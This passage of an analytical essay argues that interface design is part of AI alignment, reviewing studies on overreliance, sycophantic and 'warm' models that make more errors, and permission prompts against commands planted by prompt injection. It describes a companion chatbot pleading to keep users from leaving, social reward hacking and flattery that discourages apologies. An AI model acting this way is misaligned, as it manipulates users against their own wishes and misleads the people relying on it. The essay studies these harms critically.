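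The scheme also suggests improvements. Terry and colleagues describe a spreadsheet tool that writes code, translates it into plain-language steps the user can edit, and writes new code from the edited steps. A permission prompt built this way could help people who can't read a shell command, provided the translation was accurate.

But a system can give its user exactly what they want and still harm somebody else. If a person turns the dial to profit and receives a dishonest report, the system has largely satisfied these three kinds of alignment. Terry and colleagues also deliberately leave out deceptive AI and AI that exploits loopholes in its goals.

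Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues come to interface design through the study of mistakes. They trace overreliance to the model (flattery, unwarranted certainty), the system around it (explanations, friction) and the user (limited time, habits of trust), and they propose remedies at each level. For example, a developer can train a model to express doubt accurately, and a designer can remove the typing indicator that makes software look like a person writing. The researchers doubt that better models will eliminate overreliance, because rarer and more convincing mistakes are harder to notice. They also expect education to be less effective when the product encourages overreliance.

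### When the user changes too

Shen and colleagues propose "bidirectional alignment", which means both fitting AI to people and helping people understand, criticise and adapt to AI. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, describe it as a continuing process in which both sides adapt. The obvious danger is that changing the person is one way to make a person and a machine agree. *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports that mutual adaptation made a system more robust, though the tests used stand-ins for people. It acknowledges that limits on AI's influence over human thinking need wider debate.

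This danger is greatest in long relationships, the subject of *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025). A companion that someone talks to every day can change what they want, whereas alignment research has usually treated a person's preferences as fixed and independent of the AI. Kirk and colleagues call it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues to get what its objective rewards, such as longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. If Maya keeps users talking by pleading, and they come to enjoy feeling needed, the problem won't show up in their ratings.

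Kirk and colleagues connect emotional tactics that discourage users from leaving to corrigibility, a classic topic in AI safety. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting. Maya's plea is a mild case, but the system is still working against a user who is trying to end the interaction. If we would call this an alignment problem in a robot, it would be odd to call it only a design problem in an app.

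Interfaces can also affect later training. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment needs both better algorithms and interfaces that help people understand, verify and evaluate what models produce. If a company trains its model on people's ratings, and the rating screen makes mistakes hard to see, the company will reward confident mistakes. Redesigning the screen is then part of improving the training.

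### Five objections

An interface does not change how the model behaves elsewhere. A check button in a health app has no effect when a company connects the same model directly to its own software, with no screen. One reply is that harm happens in particular products, and that a model's good behaviour in a test does little to help users whose product encourages them to misuse it. This reply works well for overreliance but poorly for a model that deliberately deceives people, because such a model could also mislead them about whatever the interface asks them to check.

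Another developer can also remove a safeguard such as a button, and doing so is easier than retraining a model. But retraining can undo some of the effects of earlier training too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, needed only 1,617 conversations to make five models less accurate, and they retrained one of them, GPT-4o, through OpenAI's own customisation service. A law can require the button in every product on a market, and an inspector can see whether it is there.

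The objection that users adapt is strong against designs that rely on their attention, as the decline in refusals of Anthropic's planted command suggests. But many designs work even when users aren't alert. Examples include OpenAI's removal of the "discoverable" box, a file system that keeps an agent's changes provisional, and a product that has no button marked "maximize profit".

Commercial incentives are harder to dismiss. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, blame a "zero-friction" dogma for products that give one fluent answer, and propose interfaces that show people where AI systems disagree. Their main evidence is that software classified about 67% of recent research papers on human-AI interaction as favouring frictionless use. This is better evidence about researchers than about companies, and they did not test the proposed interface on users.

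There is better evidence that companies gain from pleasing people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users or flatter them too much, rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again than those whose chatbot disagreed with them. But a company that trains on its customers' ratings faces the same temptation as one that redesigns its buttons. Incentives are therefore a reason to put outside pressure on both training and interface design, not to leave interfaces out of alignment.

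The remaining objection is that if every design choice that affects people counts as alignment, the term covers ordinary product safety and stops being useful. Meta's public feed shows the problem, since people could have published family photos by the same mistake. A reasonable test is whether the design affects how people direct, correct or evaluate what the AI does, or makes the AI itself act against them. By this test, the dial, the permission prompts, the check button and the prying chatbots belong to alignment, but the share buttons do not. The privacy panel is borderline, because it changes what information the AI receives but not what the AI does with that information.

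Calling something product safety doesn't make it less important. It helps to call the other cases "alignment" because the same failure can have causes in both the model and the interface, and a team responsible for only one of them may not find it.

### Warm models make more mistakes

Warmth affects both what a model asserts and how people take it, so these can't be neatly divided between training and interface design. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from real conversations to sound warmer, and instructed it to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

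| Test of the warm models | Increase in errors over the originals (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain questions, average | 7.4 |
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Questions from a user who expressed sadness | 11.9 |
| Questions from a user who stated a wrong belief | 11.0 |

The abstract reports error-rate increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average increase for plain questions. That average is still large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly showed no decline, so a company that relied on them could have released the warm versions without noticing the additional errors.

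To test whether retraining of any kind would make the models worse, the researchers also trained three of them on replies rewritten to be cold and direct. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better. The warm versions also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only to 7.0 points.

The researchers also used a system prompt to ask three models to be warm, without retraining them, and this test matters most for the division between training and interface. Accuracy fell again, though less consistently and usually by less. In the worst cases, where the user had stated a wrong belief, it fell by up to 14 points. A product team that writes "be warm and caring" into Maya's system prompt to set the tone may also be making the medical advice worse without realizing it.

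Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest that the models learned this from people, who often soften the truth to be kind, or from raters who prefer warmth to correctness. If so, examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, might teach a model to be both warm and accurate. The five models date from 2024, and companies may use more careful methods today, so the exact figures probably don't describe current products. The experiment also measured only the models' answers, not what people did with them.

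People found the false claims of Liao and Sundar's health assistant more credible when its manner was chatty. Warmth may therefore both produce more wrong answers and make people more willing to accept them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a plain chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong and users accept half of the wrong ones, so 10 in every 100 answers are both wrong and accepted. If warmth raises the error rate to 27% and acceptance of wrong answers to 60%, that figure rises to about 16. Fixing only the model would lower it to 12 and fixing only the interface would lower it to 13.5, so a company would have to fix both to get back to 10.

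### Flattery in any tone

Cheng and colleagues' three experiments are the best evidence that changing how a system presents its replies cannot prevent some harms. In two of them, about 1,600 people imagined being in a quarrel in which online readers had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds talking with a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own.

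People whose AI took their side felt more in the right, by 1.5 to 2.0 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and by 1.0 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right. In letters to the other person, 50% of those with the sycophantic AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

One of the two experiments with imagined quarrels also varied the reply's tone, which was either warm and humanlike or neutral. The other varied whether people were told that the reply came from a person or an AI. People trusted the reply more and rated it more highly when they were told it came from a person. But neither the tone nor the label significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither significantly changed the effect of sycophancy.

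This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a notice saying "this is an AI" will protect people from flattery, but it isn't conclusive. Each experiment had about 800 people, which may be too few to detect a modest interaction, and each person read only one reply. The comparison also has no neutral version because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The AI that didn't flatter people told them they were in the wrong, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of praise and criticism.

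The result seems to conflict with Liao and Sundar's experiment, in which tone affected belief. One possible reason is that Liao and Sundar's assistant was chatty in several ways at once, while Cheng and colleagues changed only the style of a written reply. The subject may also matter, because someone reading an unfamiliar claim about ginger and cancer has little to go on except how credible the source seems, while someone told they were right in a quarrel may need no more persuading, whoever says it.

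Developers can address sycophancy through system prompts as well as training. Both chatbots in the live experiment ran on GPT-4o, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version of the paper. One was prompted to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. These prompts were a few sentences that any developer could write, and they changed how people judged their own behaviour.

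The more useful boundary separates what changes the AI's replies (training and system prompts) from what changes how people deal with those replies (labels, buttons, defaults and warnings). Product teams often write the system prompt along with the rest of the interface, but they should test it as carefully as a change to the model.

### What training and interfaces can each reach

Training can address mistakes that no user could catch, such as a plausible error in a medical answer with no source to check. It also applies when there is no screen, such as when one program calls another. But a model can't learn in training who will see a particular conversation, whether a company will keep its promise to delete it, or whether the user can undo an agent's next action. An interface can show people all three.

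An interface can also leave a decision to the person whose wishes matter. A well-trained assistant may know that an airport lounge pass costs $25, but not whether this traveller wants one today. Plans also depend on what the user wants, which is probably part of why Claude Code's users reject them so often.

Some checks can work without a better model or an attentive user. Anthropic ran the dangerous commands from its test with planted prompts through an automated classifier, separate software that allows or blocks actions. According to Hyrax, a website that reported the results, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), far more than the human testers refused. It also did not get worse as sessions went on. Willison quotes an Anthropic employee as saying that nearly everyone at the company uses the mode that relies on the classifier.

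The catch rate doesn't show how many safe commands the classifier would also block. But the gap is so wide that asking people to recognise dangerous shell commands looks like a poor use of their attention. Their attention would be more useful for reviewing plans, purchases and messages, where the right answer depends on what the user wants.

### Who decides how much friction people bear

Friction takes up everyone's time, even if it protects only a few people. A question that takes five seconds to answer, shown once a day to a million people, uses about 1,400 hours a day in total. Someone has to decide whether the protection justifies that time, and each possible decision-maker has a weakness.

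Users know their own aims but may prefer a design that protects them less, as participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study did. Companies have the data to find out which designs work, but they may lose customers by acting on what they find. Legislators can overrule both, but they tend to write one rule for people with very different needs.

The most important consideration is who would bear the harm. Someone who asks an AI to inflate an expenses claim shouldn't be able to switch off a safeguard just because it is annoying, since the employer pays. The same applies to an office worker who pastes a customer's date of birth into a chatbot, since the customer bears the risk. Laws already set stricter limits for children, who are less able to judge the risks.

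When adults risk only their own time, money or feelings, the case for overruling them is much weaker. A good default that is easy to change seems right, as long as people can see what they are giving up. The right amount of help can also vary by person. Terry and colleagues point out that a novice programmer may need more assistance than an expert to understand the same code, so a delay or an explanation that helps the novice may only irritate the expert.

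Kirk and colleagues raise a harder case, where what a person wants now conflicts with what they want for themselves in the long run. They mention friction that would steer people away from AI help to preserve their skills. A student might be grateful for this after an exam. But an office worker who wants to finish a routine letter has no reason to accept a lesson in writing one, and a company that imposes the lesson is deciding what sort of person its customer should be.

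One way to respect both wishes is to let people set limits in advance. A user could tell Maya on Sunday to end conversations at eleven, and Maya would do so on Tuesday night even if the user wanted to go on. This would still restrict the user, but by a rule they chose. People may still put off the decision, as Yan's participants mostly did when they wrote rules for an assistant. A limit on late conversations might work better, since people choosing a bedtime know roughly what they are giving up.

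Companies should not be the only judges of their own designs, because they benefit when people use their products for longer. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require tests of a model's behaviour, including sycophancy, before its release. For a companion like Maya, such a test should cover the finished product, including its system prompt, memory and farewell messages, because a test of the underlying model alone would miss the messages that ask users to stay.
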